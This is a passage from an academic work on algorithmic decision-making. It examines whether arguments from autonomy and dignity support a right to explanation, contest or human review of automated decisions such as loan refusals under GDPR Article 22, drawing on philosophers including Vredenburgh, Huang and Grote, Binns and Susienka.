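Lawmakers can also be mistaken about whether a rule serves its purpose. In 1992 the Commission feared that people would trust a computer's result too readily. Under Article 22(3), an automated refusal goes to a human reviewer who works for the company that used the score and will normally see it. If the Commission was right about deference, the reviewer will tend to confirm the refusal, and the remedy will fail because of the same deference that was meant to justify it. If reviewers think for themselves, the remedy may work well, but then the danger was smaller than the Commission supposed.

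## The argument from autonomy

Autonomy appears in the legal record mostly in passing, in the German census judgment and the preamble to Convention 108+. Neither text explains how contesting a loan refusal would help someone run their own life. Philosophers have tried to explain this, and they usually begin with information. If the upholsterer doesn't know why the bank refused her, she can't plan around the refusal or argue with it. The three versions of this argument below support noticeably different rights.

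### Knowing what shapes one's life

In *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) start from the idea of autonomy as self-government. They add that a person's motives must be her own, and that someone can lack autonomy over one matter, such as which projects her employer gives her, and still govern her life as a whole.

The argument for information runs as follows:

1. People govern their own lives only if they can bring their values to bear on the important parts of them.
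2. They can't do this without information about the systems that shape those parts.
3. Respecting someone's autonomy means not keeping such information from them without good reason, and sometimes it means supplying it.
4. So when an automated system restricts a person's options in an important matter, that person has a claim to information about it, although weightier considerations can defeat the claim.

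Carmen Arroyo, an American, wanted her severely injured son Mikhail to move into her apartment. The building's manager ordered an automated background check, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no charge, date or outcome, and the manager turned him down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime, but Arroyo couldn't rebut the accusation because nobody would give her the details. On this view, she would have had a claim to those details even if they had come too late to use, because making sense of a serious setback is itself part of governing one's life. A well-meant lie can wrong a person for the same reason, even if it doesn't change what she does.

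Information isn't always enough. An Arkansas woman lost a job at the Red Cross because a screening company had confused her with a namesake in Illinois who faced a drugs charge. She found out about the mistake, but the company still wouldn't correct its report. The argument therefore has to include an entitlement to have false data corrected, and it then supports a narrow right to contest. The upholsterer could dispute a wrong figure in her file, but nothing so far shows that she may dispute what the bank concludes from accurate ones.

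Bram Vaassen, in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022), reaches a similar position from the value of knowing causes. People shape their lives by working out what leads to what, and someone who can't tell what caused a refusal can't use it to decide what to do next. Opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions can therefore hinder people's pursuit of their own goals. This objection applies even to an accurate and unbiased model, so it is attractive to anyone who wants a ground that will still hold as models improve. It applies equally to a human committee that never gives reasons.

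### Speaking for oneself

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what makes institutions fair. The model case is Kafka's *The Trial*, whose protagonist, Josef K., never learns what he is accused of, so he can't adapt his behaviour to the rules or contest the verdict. Vredenburgh calls what he lacks "informed self-advocacy".

1. Some institutions have great power over people's prospects, and people can't realistically avoid them.
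2. Such institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can make their interests known to those in charge, adapt to the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.
3. People can't do these things well without explanations of the rules and the reasons for them.
4. Institutions can provide such explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to explanations.

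Contesting a decision is one way to hold the decision-maker to account. It also protects people's ability to plan, since there is little sense in working towards something for years if they can't expect mistakes to be corrected along the way. Vredenburgh treats explanation and appeal as belonging together. Someone refused state benefits needs an explanation to tell whether to appeal, and an appeals process to get the refusal overturned.

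People may need an explanation to contest a decision even when they have evidence of a mistake. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill service jobs, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm's father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants with only this evidence wouldn't have recognised its significance. They would have needed the employer to explain why it thought the test was relevant to the job before they could dispute its reasons.

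The explanation can be fairly general. The bank would owe the upholsterer the rule it applied, for instance that a fall in yearly income counts heavily, and its reason for thinking the rule is a good one, but not the calculation. Vredenburgh's example is an Australian system that accused welfare claimants of owing money after spreading their yearly income evenly across the year. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with seasonal work could correct mistaken debts without an explanation of their own case.

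Vredenburgh counts even private institutions as unavoidable if they distribute goods that people need for a fair chance in life, and treats credit as one of these goods. Banks therefore qualify, even though the upholsterer can try another lender. The duty varies with the circumstances. For example, it matters less that any one lender gives a personal explanation if lenders use several different scoring models.

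I would hesitate to file this under autonomy without qualification, because premise 2 rests on fairness and legitimacy.

Vredenburgh mentions personal autonomy by name only as a limit on what institutions may ask of people, because disputing decisions takes time from their other pursuits. An upholsterer who has to master credit scoring, for example, has less time for upholstery. Vredenburgh therefore proposes that institutions provide free experts and advocates, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers.

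### Planning over years

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, centre the argument on planning. Someone may count on a loan to buy a car, on the car to reach a better-paid job, and on the job to support a family. Refusing the loan disrupts all of these plans.

1. A good life for a mature adult includes plans that extend over months and years.
2. Algorithms and bureaucracies control many of the steps in such plans.
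3. People can reasonably make these plans only if they can trust that they will be able to set an unfavourable decision right.
4. So people need dependable ways of getting such decisions reversed, and need to know that they have them.

Because this good must be "dependable", one lucky reversal doesn't provide it, just as one favour doesn't make someone a friend. A friend would also help if circumstances were different, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want institutions to be reliable in the same way.

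They use "recourse" broadly, for two remedies that differ in practice. If the bank's data are correct, the upholsterer needs to know what to change before she applies again, which is recourse in the narrower sense. If the data are wrong, she needs an appeal. Since the bank often can't tell which situation she is in, they suggest a letter that covers both. It would list the changes that would have led to approval, with a contact in case she believes her file should already show them and a deadline for making them if not.

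The date matters because scoring models change. De Toni, Teso and colleagues showed, mathematically and in experiments, that recommendations from even the more robust methods can stop working over time unless conditions stay the same, which they consider unlikely. If the upholsterer spends a year raising her income to last year's threshold and finds that the bank has changed it, the advice has damaged the planning it was meant to support. A bank that gives such advice should therefore honour it for a stated period.

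Useful advice also has to fit the person's circumstances. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, follow the capability approach in ethics and judge recourse by the real options it gives people. A single parent who is told to work twenty more hours a week gains few real options.

The planning argument strongly supports giving people advice about the future, but it gives weaker support for letting them contest past decisions. A bank could tell every refused applicant exactly how to qualify next year without hearing any appeals. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano can object that nobody should plan around a system that never corrects its errors. That is right, but it makes appeals valuable because they improve reliability. The upholsterer's claim to an appeal then depends on how many errors the system makes and whether appeals catch them.

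### Which errors an explanation reveals

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) examine how having an explanation differs from being able to contest a decision. They define contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which includes having it reviewed, corrected or rerun. The information need only show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to trigger a review. On this definition, a bank could make a refusal contestable and then ignore the applicant's letter, so a right to contest must also include a duty to answer.

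Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a decision from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model at all, and from recourse, which is cooperative because the applicant accepts the decision and wants advice. Contesting is adversarial because the applicant suspects a mistake and the bank may prefer that she doesn't find it.

They then test counterfactual explanations, which state how the result would have changed if some fact about the person had been different. A program can produce these easily, without access to the model's inner workings. An invented scoring rule for the €8,000 loan shows the difficulty. The bank gives two points for every €1,000 the upholsterer earned last year, subtracts one point for every €1,000 of debt and eight points for payments to a clinic, and lends if the score is at least 30. She earned €21,000 instead of her usual €28,000 because of her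 hospital stay. Her file shows debts of €9,000, although she now owes only €3,000. With the clinic payments, her score is 42 − 9 − 8 = 25, and the bank refuses the loan.

| What the bank could truthfully write | What she could do with it |
|---|---|
| "You would have qualified with an income of €23,500." (47 − 9 − 8 = 30) | Argue that last year was untypical. She learns nothing about the false debt or the clinic payments. |
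| "You would have qualified with debts of €4,000." (42 − 4 − 8 = 30) | See at once that the file is wrong, because she owes only €3,000. |
| "You would have qualified without the payments to a clinic." (42 − 9 = 33) | Object that the bank used health data against her. |

All three statements are true, so a bank that sends her only the one about income has not lied, and it has given her the best advice for next year. But it has withheld the two facts most likely to embarrass it. Huang and Grote call the existence of many true counterfactuals the Rashomon problem. The problem is worse for contesting than for recourse, because people usually cannot change the features that matter to a discrimination claim, such as race or age, and a program designed to find practical advice will leave those features out.

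Testing one feature at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With three suspect yes-or-no features there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Errors in the data are easier to deal with, though counterfactuals are a poor way to find them. The upholsterer discovers the false debt only if the bank happens to mention debt. Huang and Grote recommend showing applicants the record and asking whether it is correct.

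A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. In their example, a hospital's program predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" gives him grounds to object only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him. The upholsterer can object more easily because she knows why her income fell.

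None of the three statements in the table would expose a fault in the scoring rule itself. For example, the bank may have based its points on salaried borrowers, when self-employed people repay just as reliably after one bad year. She would need figures on many other borrowers to show this, and Huang and Grote leave that kind of checking to experts.

Their remedy is to let applicants ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. The limit protects other people's data and stops anyone from reconstructing the model. They admit that this costs money and might not produce the evidence an applicant needs. Their findings are awkward for the argument from autonomy, because the cheap explanation helps applicants plan but is poorly suited to contesting a decision, and the information they would need to contest it is expensive.

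### What the applicant governs

The loan decision belongs to the bank, but the upholsterer decides how to respond to it, whether by repairing the old van, applying elsewhere, or waiting until her accounts look better. She also has a strong claim to a say in the facts the bank records about her. These are good reasons to give her information, let her correct the file and let her add what it leaves out, but they don't require a human to review the case.

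Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan, and she writes to explain that a hospital stay had reduced her income. In one case, a loan officer reads the letter and replies only that the refusal stands. In another, a program reads it and replies that the refusal stands because her debts would be too high even at her usual income, and it gives the figure she would have to reach. The program's reply leaves her better able to run her life. Having an officer review the letter would make her freer only if the officer told her something she could use or was more likely than the program to change the result.

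Defenders of human review can add a premise to close the gap, but most such premises rely on a value other than autonomy. The claim that people notice things programs miss appeals to accuracy, and the claim that only a person can properly acknowledge the applicant appeals to dignity. The applicant might prefer a human anyway, and autonomy does give weight to people's choices. But a preference about how someone else conducts their business isn't yet a matter of governing oneself, and other applicants would prefer the program.

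Secrecy provides a better argument for connecting autonomy to human involvement. A bank may have good reason to hide part of its method, for instance to stop applicants from gaming it. The upholsterer then can't check the decision herself, but a human who understands the system could check it for her. This suggests that the reviewer should act on her behalf, as an independent expert or a regulator might, but the reviewer she gets under Article 22 acts for the bank.

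Vredenburgh's proposed helpers would also be on the applicant's side, and could be "human or algorithmic". Where an institution distributes benefits, programs could answer most questions, leaving human experts free to help people who need to appeal. The case for human experts is stronger where an institution can do people serious harm, as in criminal justice. A loan of €8,000 falls somewhere between these, and the argument does not establish exactly where a program stops being good enough.

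### Critics of the right to explanation

Versions of the argument that rely on a right to an explanation lose support if people have no such right. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, accepts that explanations can protect autonomy but raises three difficulties. First, it is unclear whether anyone can reliably identify what made the difference in a very complex model. Second, some purposes require the reasons behind a decision, and there may be no reasons behind a machine's decision. Third, even where explanations are possible, the right would require institutions to be far more open than anyone ever asked bank managers to be.

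The most serious difficulty concerns reasons. Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you. Suppose a lender rejects a mortgage application because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The lender may use loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth. The applicant needs to know which in order to judge whether the refusal was fair. She can't learn this from the counterfactual, because in both cases she would have been approved with a long-term loan history.

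Vredenburgh's version can answer much of this, because it requires the bank to justify the rule and doesn't depend on the model having motives. People at the bank chose to use loan history, or chose a model that uses it, and they can be asked why they consider that acceptable. If they can't explain, the applicant has learned that the rule is worth contesting. This version therefore requires a human to justify the rule, but not to review each case.

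On cost, Vredenburgh points out that American credit law already requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, and that similar duties exist in employment and administrative law. A simpler model can often approximate a complex one well enough to state its general rules. But an approximation can mislead, and an applicant who wrongly thinks she understands a refusal may be worse off than one who knows she doesn't. Vredenburgh accepts that some processes are too opaque to satisfy the right, and would rule them out where they impose serious harms and people have no chance to learn how to comply.

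Taylor would rather evaluate the outcomes of automated decisions. If a system consistently favours the rich, we can object without knowing how it works. This is sensible advice for a regulator, but it does little for the upholsterer, who could read an excellent audit of the bank's lending and still not know whether to wait a year or pay off a debt. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve autonomy, and Huang and Grote object more bluntly that it leaves out the individual's agency.

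In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that there is no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider several versions, including a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained and one based on public reason, the idea that citizens should be able to accept the justification for how others exercise power over them. According to a notice from their research network, MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, they conclude that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. In the case of the false debt, for example, the upholsterer would get her loan without any account of how the model works if the bank let her check her file and reran the score. So someone could reject a right to explanation and still defend a right to contest, provided that people could contest effectively without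 an explanation. Huang and Grote's examples suggest that they can when the data are wrong, but not in most cases of discrimination.

Thomas Grote has written on both sides of this dispute. In *A Minimalist Account of the Right To Explanation* (2025), Grote and Norbert Paulo argue that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical and specialist knowledge that most people don't have. They favour something closer to medicine, where patients rely on independent institutions to establish that a treatment is safe. Case workers could supply the missing expertise, but a case worker who frames the questions, reads the results and writes the objection is doing much of the self-advocacy for the applicant. This should trouble those who value the applicant's own understanding. If autonomy instead means getting to pursue one's own plans, such help needn't be a problem, since people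 hire lawyers for the same reason.

### Whether self-advocacy is enough

Other philosophers accept that decision-makers owe people something like an explanation but doubt that self-advocacy is the reason. Grant, Behrends and Basl appeal to duties of consideration in *What we owe to decision-subjects* (2025). A bank deciding about someone must take proper account of the relevant facts about them and respond to those facts in the right way, which it may be unable to do with a system it doesn't understand. Dishaw's *The right to justification* (2025) defends a right to the reasons for the particular decision, which is more than Vredenburgh's general rules would provide. Huang and Grote read both works as replacing self-advocacy with something more basic.

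Suppose the upholsterer inherits a van the day after the refusal. She no longer needs the loan, has no plans that involve borrowing and wouldn't appeal if she could. If the bank still owes her a justification, that can't be because she needs one to advocate for herself. Vredenburgh can answer that rights protect interests people generally have, and that a bank can't check each applicant's plans before deciding whether to explain itself. Similarly, doctors have to inform all their patients about an operation, although few refuse it. This explains why she keeps the right, but not any feeling that the bank would wrong her in particular by saying nothing. Those who have that feeling have a reason to look for the right's ground in how the bank treats her.

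Seth Lazar, as Taylor reports him, adds a value that belongs to the public. He argues that automated decision-making intensifies existing relations of power, and that those who authorise that power must be able to determine whether others use it legitimately. This would give journalists and voters a claim to know how the scoring works even if no applicant asked. Lazar's argument supplements self-advocacy and is close to the worry about domination, but it gives the upholsterer no special claim about her own refusal.

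### Refusing an AI diagnosis

In medicine, people who agree that a right exists still disagree about what grounds it. In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They appeal to the physician's role in helping patients form and act on their own preferences, to the bias and opacity of AI systems, and to rational concerns about what the technology may do to society.

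Iñigo de Miguel Beriain replied in the same year, accepting the right but rejecting part of its justification. If the right depended on patients having rational concerns, somebody would have to judge whether each patient's beliefs, including religious and political ones, were rational. Beriain bases the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead, so that a patient may refuse for reasons that others find silly. But Beriain would not allow a refusal of AI that would cost too much, require a physician to cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, or deprive other patients of adequate care.

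A right to contest based on concerns about bias and opacity should shrink as developers fix those problems, but one based on autonomy and pluralism can remain even when the system is excellent. This is because the patient doesn't have to show that the system is flawed to invoke a right based on autonomy and pluralism.

Patients already have authority over what happens to their bodies, and they use it when they refuse a diagnostic method. The upholsterer has no comparable authority over the bank's money, so she can decline to apply for a loan, but she can't refuse an automated assessment for any reason she likes. Autonomy also gives her a claim to information and a chance to correct or add to it. Ploug and Holm, too, treat contesting separately from refusing. *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020) argues that patients who want to contest a diagnosis need to know about the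 system's use of data, its possible biases, its performance, and how it shares the work with medical staff.

### The four loans

On the view that people should be able to understand important events in their lives, the applicant who thinks a person read her form has a claim to be told that no person did. The planning argument supports that claim only if knowing the truth would change her plans. It might well, since she borrowed from her brother without knowing that there was anything to contest.

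Even if the refusal is correct, autonomy supports giving the applicant an explanation and advice about how to qualify, which may be worth more to her than a review. Its support for the review itself is weaker. The only argument left is that nobody knows the refusal is correct until somebody checks, and defenders of accuracy can argue the same.

The loan officer's two hundred signatures do not increase anyone's autonomy, and they may mislead applicants about how the bank decides. But autonomy gives no reason to treat an unexplained decision by a careful human differently from these. On this argument, Article 22 is wrong to cover only solely automated decisions, and a duty to explain that also covers decisions involving humans, like the one in Article 86 of the AI Act, fits better.

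The better machine satisfies the argument from autonomy almost completely. If the bank replaced it with a less accurate human reviewer to protect the applicant's autonomy, she could fairly complain that her plans had become less secure.

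## The argument from dignity

If a bank's program reads the upholsterer's letter, answers it well and rarely makes mistakes, the bank has done almost everything that autonomy requires. Someone who still objects to a machine settling the matter probably has dignity in mind, but the word covers several complaints. She might say that the bank treated her as an object, that it judged her by what other borrowers had done, or that nobody at the bank ever considered her.

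Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers the word "dignity" useful only once a fuller theory gives it content. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using the word in five senses, including equality, liberty and the status of an institution. Schopenhauer thought moralists used it to hide their lack of any real basis for morals. Each of the upholsterer's complaints rests on a different theory, and the theories support different rights.

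### The object formula

The comparison with a parcel goes back to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that we must always treat humanity as an end and never only as a means. In the 1950s the German constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig turned this into the object formula. His original wording also mentions degrading a person to a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Germany's Constitutional Court relied on the idea in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane under certain conditions. The court wrote, in a phrase Huq quotes, that such action treats people "as objects and at the same time deprived of their rights".

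Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, apply the formula to scoring systems. Their case comes to this:

1. A person has a worth that doesn't depend on her usefulness, so nobody may treat her as a mere object for reaching their own goals.
2. Someone treats her that way if they reduce her to a few numbers, sort her into a ready-made category and decide an important matter on that basis alone.
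3. Solely automated decisions work like this, and usually nobody considers anything else about her situation.
4. So a solely automated decision on an important matter violates her dignity.

Orwat and colleagues are more cautious. They write that a violation *can* result, and admit that nobody has yet worked out criteria for telling when it does.

The second premise is the weak one. The passengers on the plane would have died for other people's safety, with no say in the matter. The upholsterer applied for a loan, and the bank looked at her finances to decide whether to grant it. Both hoped to profit, and Kant objected only to treating people *merely* as means. A loan officer who adds up points on a paper form and refuses everyone below 30 also reduces applicants to numbers, just as much as a machine does. Orwat and colleagues accept that officials who work with personal data also treat people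 as numbers. They think full automation is different because usually nobody looks beyond the numbers, but that is also true when a human officer is careless.

The Constitutional Court has warned against applying the formula mechanically. In a 1970 judgment on wiretapping, it observed that people are often mere objects of circumstances, and even of the law, which they must obey regardless of their interests. It required something more for a violation of dignity, such as treatment that shows contempt for a person or calls into question their status as a subject.

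Favourable decisions raise a further problem. If the program had approved the loan, it would have reduced the upholsterer to the same numbers, so by this argument the bank would have violated her dignity even though it lent her the €8,000. A defender can accept this and say that the bank would have wronged her but she wouldn't have minded, because she got the loan. The French ban of 1978 fits this position fairly well. Most people will find the position hard to believe, though, and will look for the wrong in something that happens only to the applicants the bank refuses.

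### Answering back

On one reading of the object formula, a person becomes a mere object when nothing she says can affect what others do with her. The phrase from the 2006 ruling suggests something similar, because it links treatment as an object to the loss of rights. Convention 108+ also comes close to this reading, since it is directed against decisions that ignore the person's views.

This version explains why the successful applicant has no complaint: she has nothing to reply to. It also explains why people mostly tolerate officials who apply rules and averages, as long as they can appeal. It is probably the best form of the object formula, and it supports a right to contest.

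The argument from dignity gives much less support to a right to human intervention. If the bank has committed to changing the result whenever a letter gives good reason to, the upholsterer can make a difference by writing to a program. The argument also applies to a loan officer who won't hear appeals, so it gives no reason to confine the right to automated decisions.

### Consenting to a machine's decision

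The EU's Charter and the German Basic Law both declare human dignity inviolable, yet Article 22 of the GDPR lets a bank automate its decision if the applicant explicitly consents. If an automated refusal violates her dignity, it is hard to see how her consent could make it acceptable. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a mayor's ban on dwarf-throwing, a nightclub entertainment, although the performer had agreed to be thrown and wanted to keep the work. By that reasoning, people can't waive their dignity, and lawmakers should delete the consent exception.

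However, consent often changes what an act is. A surgeon who operates on a willing patient commits no assault, so the patient has nothing to excuse. Similarly, an applicant who chooses the machine because she wants an answer today is using it for her own purposes, and the bank is not treating her as a mere object.

This reply works only if the consent is real. Orwat and colleagues note that people may not know what they are agreeing to if they haven't been told the criteria. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, describe take-it-or-leave-it terms and privacy notices that few users can evaluate. They want to rule out some high-stakes automation even when people have nominally agreed to it.

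The contract exception is harder to square with dignity, because it doesn't require the applicant to agree to automation at all.

One feature of Article 22 does fit the argument from dignity. The safeguards in Article 22(3) apply even to people who have explicitly consented to an automated decision, and nothing in the article lets a bank ask them to waive those safeguards. If lawmakers meant to protect something inviolable here, it was more plausibly an applicant's standing to contest a decision than her freedom from automated decisions, which she can give up by consenting.

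### Judging a person by other people

Someone who can reply may still dislike how a scoring model reaches its results. Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, quotes an experiment participant who objected to a loan refusal based on statistics about earlier borrowers: "He isn't the same person."

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, connects this complaint with a principle of individual justice, on which decision-makers should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. The argument for human judgment then runs:

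1. Justice to a person includes assessing her case on its own merits.
2. A statistical model can't do this, because it gives her whatever result fits past cases with the same recorded features.
3. A human can set the comparison aside and consider what is particular to her.
4. So only human judgment can do her individual justice.

Geddes (2022) makes a related argument about courts in *The Death of the Legal Subject*. The law has traditionally tried to understand the actual individual through careful evaluation, and predictive algorithms replace that individual with knowledge about populations.

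An invented example shows why the complaint has force and why it is hard to meet. Suppose the bank has records of 400 self-employed borrowers with the upholsterer's income and debts, and 120 of them defaulted. The model gives her a 30 per cent risk but, as Binns says of such figures, she will either repay or she won't. The bank could add a field for recent hospital stays. If 20 of the 400 had one, and 2 of those defaulted, her estimated risk would fall to 10 per cent. The new figure favours her and is probably more accurate, but the bank is still judging her by other people's records, and an estimate based on 20 cases is unreliable. With enough extra fields, she would be the only person in her group, and the model would have no past cases to learn from. Binns adds that some of the data a bank would need may never exist. For instance, the bank has no record of whether the people it refused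 would have repaid.

A loan officer who reads about the hospital stay also generalises. Probably drawing on a handful of half-remembered cases, the officer will think that people who recover from an illness usually go back to earning what they did before. *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a chapter in a book on automated banks and states, gives the example of a doctor who puts an older but healthy patient on a ventilator because she expects someone in that condition to survive the treatment. The decision is individual because the doctor ignores nothing relevant about this patient, but the patient shares the relevant facts with others. Huq similarly argues that a designer can give a program all the reasonably available information about a person, while a human may have only statistics to go on.

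If this is right, people who complain that a bank judged them as a type usually mean that it left out something important about them. That is a good complaint, and a letter can correct the omission whether a person or a program reads it. Binns's claim that only humans can do individual justice is therefore easier to defend when the program has a fixed list of inputs than when it can take in an unexpected letter.

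Some legal bodies have gone further. In a case that Orwat and colleagues report, a Finnish tribunal prohibited a lender from relying solely on protected characteristics in automated credit decisions, and stressed that figures about other people are inadequate for assessing an individual's creditworthiness. Taken literally, the second point would rule out most lending, including by humans. Even the upholsterer's own record of repaying debts counts in her favour only because people who have repaid before tend to do so again.

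Generalising is more troubling when a decision concerns something a person has already done. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop shows a blue screen 90 per cent of the time. A friend who walks past and sees a blue screen has evidence that depends on its actual colour. The owner, who is out, can be 90 per cent confident that the screen is blue, but would be just as confident if it were red. A benefits agency that fined a woman because nine in ten people with her profile had cheated would be in the owner's position, because it would have fined her even if she had not cheated.

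Huq treats a fine that ignores what people do mainly as a problem of deterrence, because it gives them no reason to behave, and concludes that the interest at stake belongs to the state. That conclusion seems too quick, because an innocent claimant has her own interest in not being blamed for other people's fraud. But a loan refusal accuses nobody of wrongdoing, since it rests on a prediction, and neither a loan officer nor a program can observe the future.

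Some facts also seem wrong to use however well they predict. The Opioid Risk Tool, discussed in *Supervising Automated Decisions*, is a questionnaire that takes into account whether a female patient suffered sexual abuse before adolescence. Doctors have used the scores to deny or withdraw treatment. One of the chapter's objections is that people should, where possible, have a chance to avoid a burden by choosing differently, and nobody chooses what others do to them. That objection applies to human officials as much as to programs.

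Binns also warns that if humans step in unevenly, some people will get individual justice and others won't. The upholsterer who writes a persuasive letter may get a careful second look, while a plasterer with the same medical history who hates writing letters gets none.

### Recognition

Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that something is lost when people hand high-stakes decisions about one another to AI, even if the AI always reaches the conclusion human experts would have reached. This claim survives most of the objections above. The argument relies on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, the respect people deserve simply as moral agents, regardless of their achievements.

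1. People owe one another recognition respect.
2. When a decision cuts to the core of someone's life, this respect requires somebody to understand what it means for her, to endorse it, and to take responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.
3. An AI system can't do that, because it has no self-consciousness, no body like ours and no share in human vulnerability.
4. So leaving such a decision to AI denies the person recognition respect, even if the decision is correct.

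Susienka's main examples are judges and doctors. Sentencing someone to life in prison ought to weigh on a judge, and we would worry about one who felt nothing. A judge who merely reads out a program's sentence hasn't made the judgment their own, so nobody has. Susienka argues that better technology wouldn't solve the problem, because even a machine that could bear moral weight would lack the obligations that people have to each other.

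On this account, the people who hand over the decisions lose something as well. A judge who has to apply a harsh law to an actual defendant may begin to question the law, and citizens who leave such judgments to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society. Similarly, a loan officer who had to refuse a dozen self-employed people a month, face to face, might well ask whether the cut-off made sense. This is a good reason to keep humans involved somewhere in lending, but it doesn't entitle the upholsterer in particular to have a human involved.

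Human officials often don't bear the weight of their decisions. The argument therefore supports a right to an attentive human, which the law can only partly deliver. It can require someone with power over the outcome to read the file and give reasons under their own name, but it can't make that person care. Susienka could reply that officials, unlike programs, have a duty to take care, and that the applicant can reproach a careless official for failing in it.

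The argument also covers fewer decisions than Article 22. Susienka limits it to high-stakes cases, especially those in which a role such as a doctor's or a judge's already creates duties to the person. The protected areas would probably be liberty, health and relationships, with the exact boundaries left to public debate. A bank has no comparable role towards a stranger who applies online for €8,000. The refusal is a serious setback for her business, but it is much less serious than a prison sentence.

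### When the human is worse

Huq disputes the assumption that human decision-makers respect people more than machines do. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may rank someone within minutes, discuss her failings in front of others, and treat her badly out of prejudice or dislike. A machine's decision is impersonal and involves no such exposure, so Huq thinks it may often be preferable on grounds of dignity.

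This is a strong objection to the idea that a human decision is always more dignified, but it does less damage to the recognition argument. A loan officer can humiliate the upholsterer only because a loan officer is the kind of being whose respect means something, so anyone who can give her recognition can also show her contempt. The upholsterer might sensibly prefer to do without both. Susienka allows for this and would let people choose an AI judge, for instance because courts have a history of treating them unfairly. This concession makes human judgment something a person can claim or decline, which fits a right to human judgment better than a ban on automated judgment.

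Huq also suggests that the wish to deal with a human may be temporary, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. The demand for human review would then be little more than an "aesthetic preference" about how we deal with the state. One can reply that ways of showing respect always depend on custom. Burial customs vary enormously, yet a family has a real grievance if a hospital mislays a body. This reply defends the duty to show respect, but not any particular way of showing it. If people came to accept a program's answer as the bank's own considered response, there might no longer be much point in insisting on a human.

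Huq concludes that people should have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision rather than a general right to a human one. This proposal depends largely on the evidence about accuracy.

### Respecting one without the other

Arguments from dignity and from autonomy often support the same reforms, but a lender can respect either without the other. It might send the upholsterer an accurate explanation, correct her file and promise to honour its advice for a year. She might then ask for a copy of her data and find that the staff have filed self-employed people with recent illnesses under "scrap". The lender would have respected her autonomy, because she could plan as well as before, but it would also have treated her with contempt.

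At another lender, an experienced officer reads everything, listens to the applicant for half an hour and refuses the loan in person, under rules that the lender keeps secret to prevent fraud. The officer takes responsibility for the refusal and is clearly sorry. The applicant has received full recognition, but she leaves without knowing what to do next. Fuller information would solve her problem with this lender, but it would not address the "scrap" file.

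### The unread signature and the better machine

Since dignity doesn't depend on feelings, the applicant who believes a person read her form has the same complaint as anyone else. If the wrong is leaving her without a reply, the bank has to tell her that a machine made the decision and that she can dispute it.

When a loan is correctly refused, the applicant's demand for individual treatment is met once a person or machine has considered all the relevant facts. That alone doesn't meet her demand for recognition, because a correct decision can be made without any person's involvement. She might also hope that a person would take pity on her and lend anyway, but Huq answers that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can claim it as a right.

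On every version of the argument, the loan officer who signs two hundred unread letters fails to respect the applicant's dignity. Nobody considered her case or took on the decision, and the signature falsely suggests that somebody did. An openly automated refusal would show her more respect. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, helps to explain why an organisation might still want the signature. Assigning control to someone clearly, even arbitrarily, can be enough for legal responsibility, and the mere appearance of control may help an institution keep the public's trust. Dignity requires more than assigned or apparent control. In the debate about autonomous weapons, most accounts of dignity require a human to be the final link before the killing and to be its cause in a meaningful sense. Davidovic thinks similar reasons may apply to some medical decisions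 and to social services.

Reading the file before signing may not be enough either. Susienka expects officials to go along with the system's output because they are under pressure to conform, and cites Karen Yeung's warning that they can become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control. The case of Eric Loomis shows how a judge can sign a sentence, and even agonise over it, without properly understanding it. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and cited scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending by a secret method. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court let the sentence stand. It said that a score must not be the determining factor, since defendants have a right to an individualised sentence, but it was satisfied that the judge had other reasons. *Supervising Automated Decisions* objects that a judge who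 doesn't know the reasons for a prediction can't know how much weight to give it.

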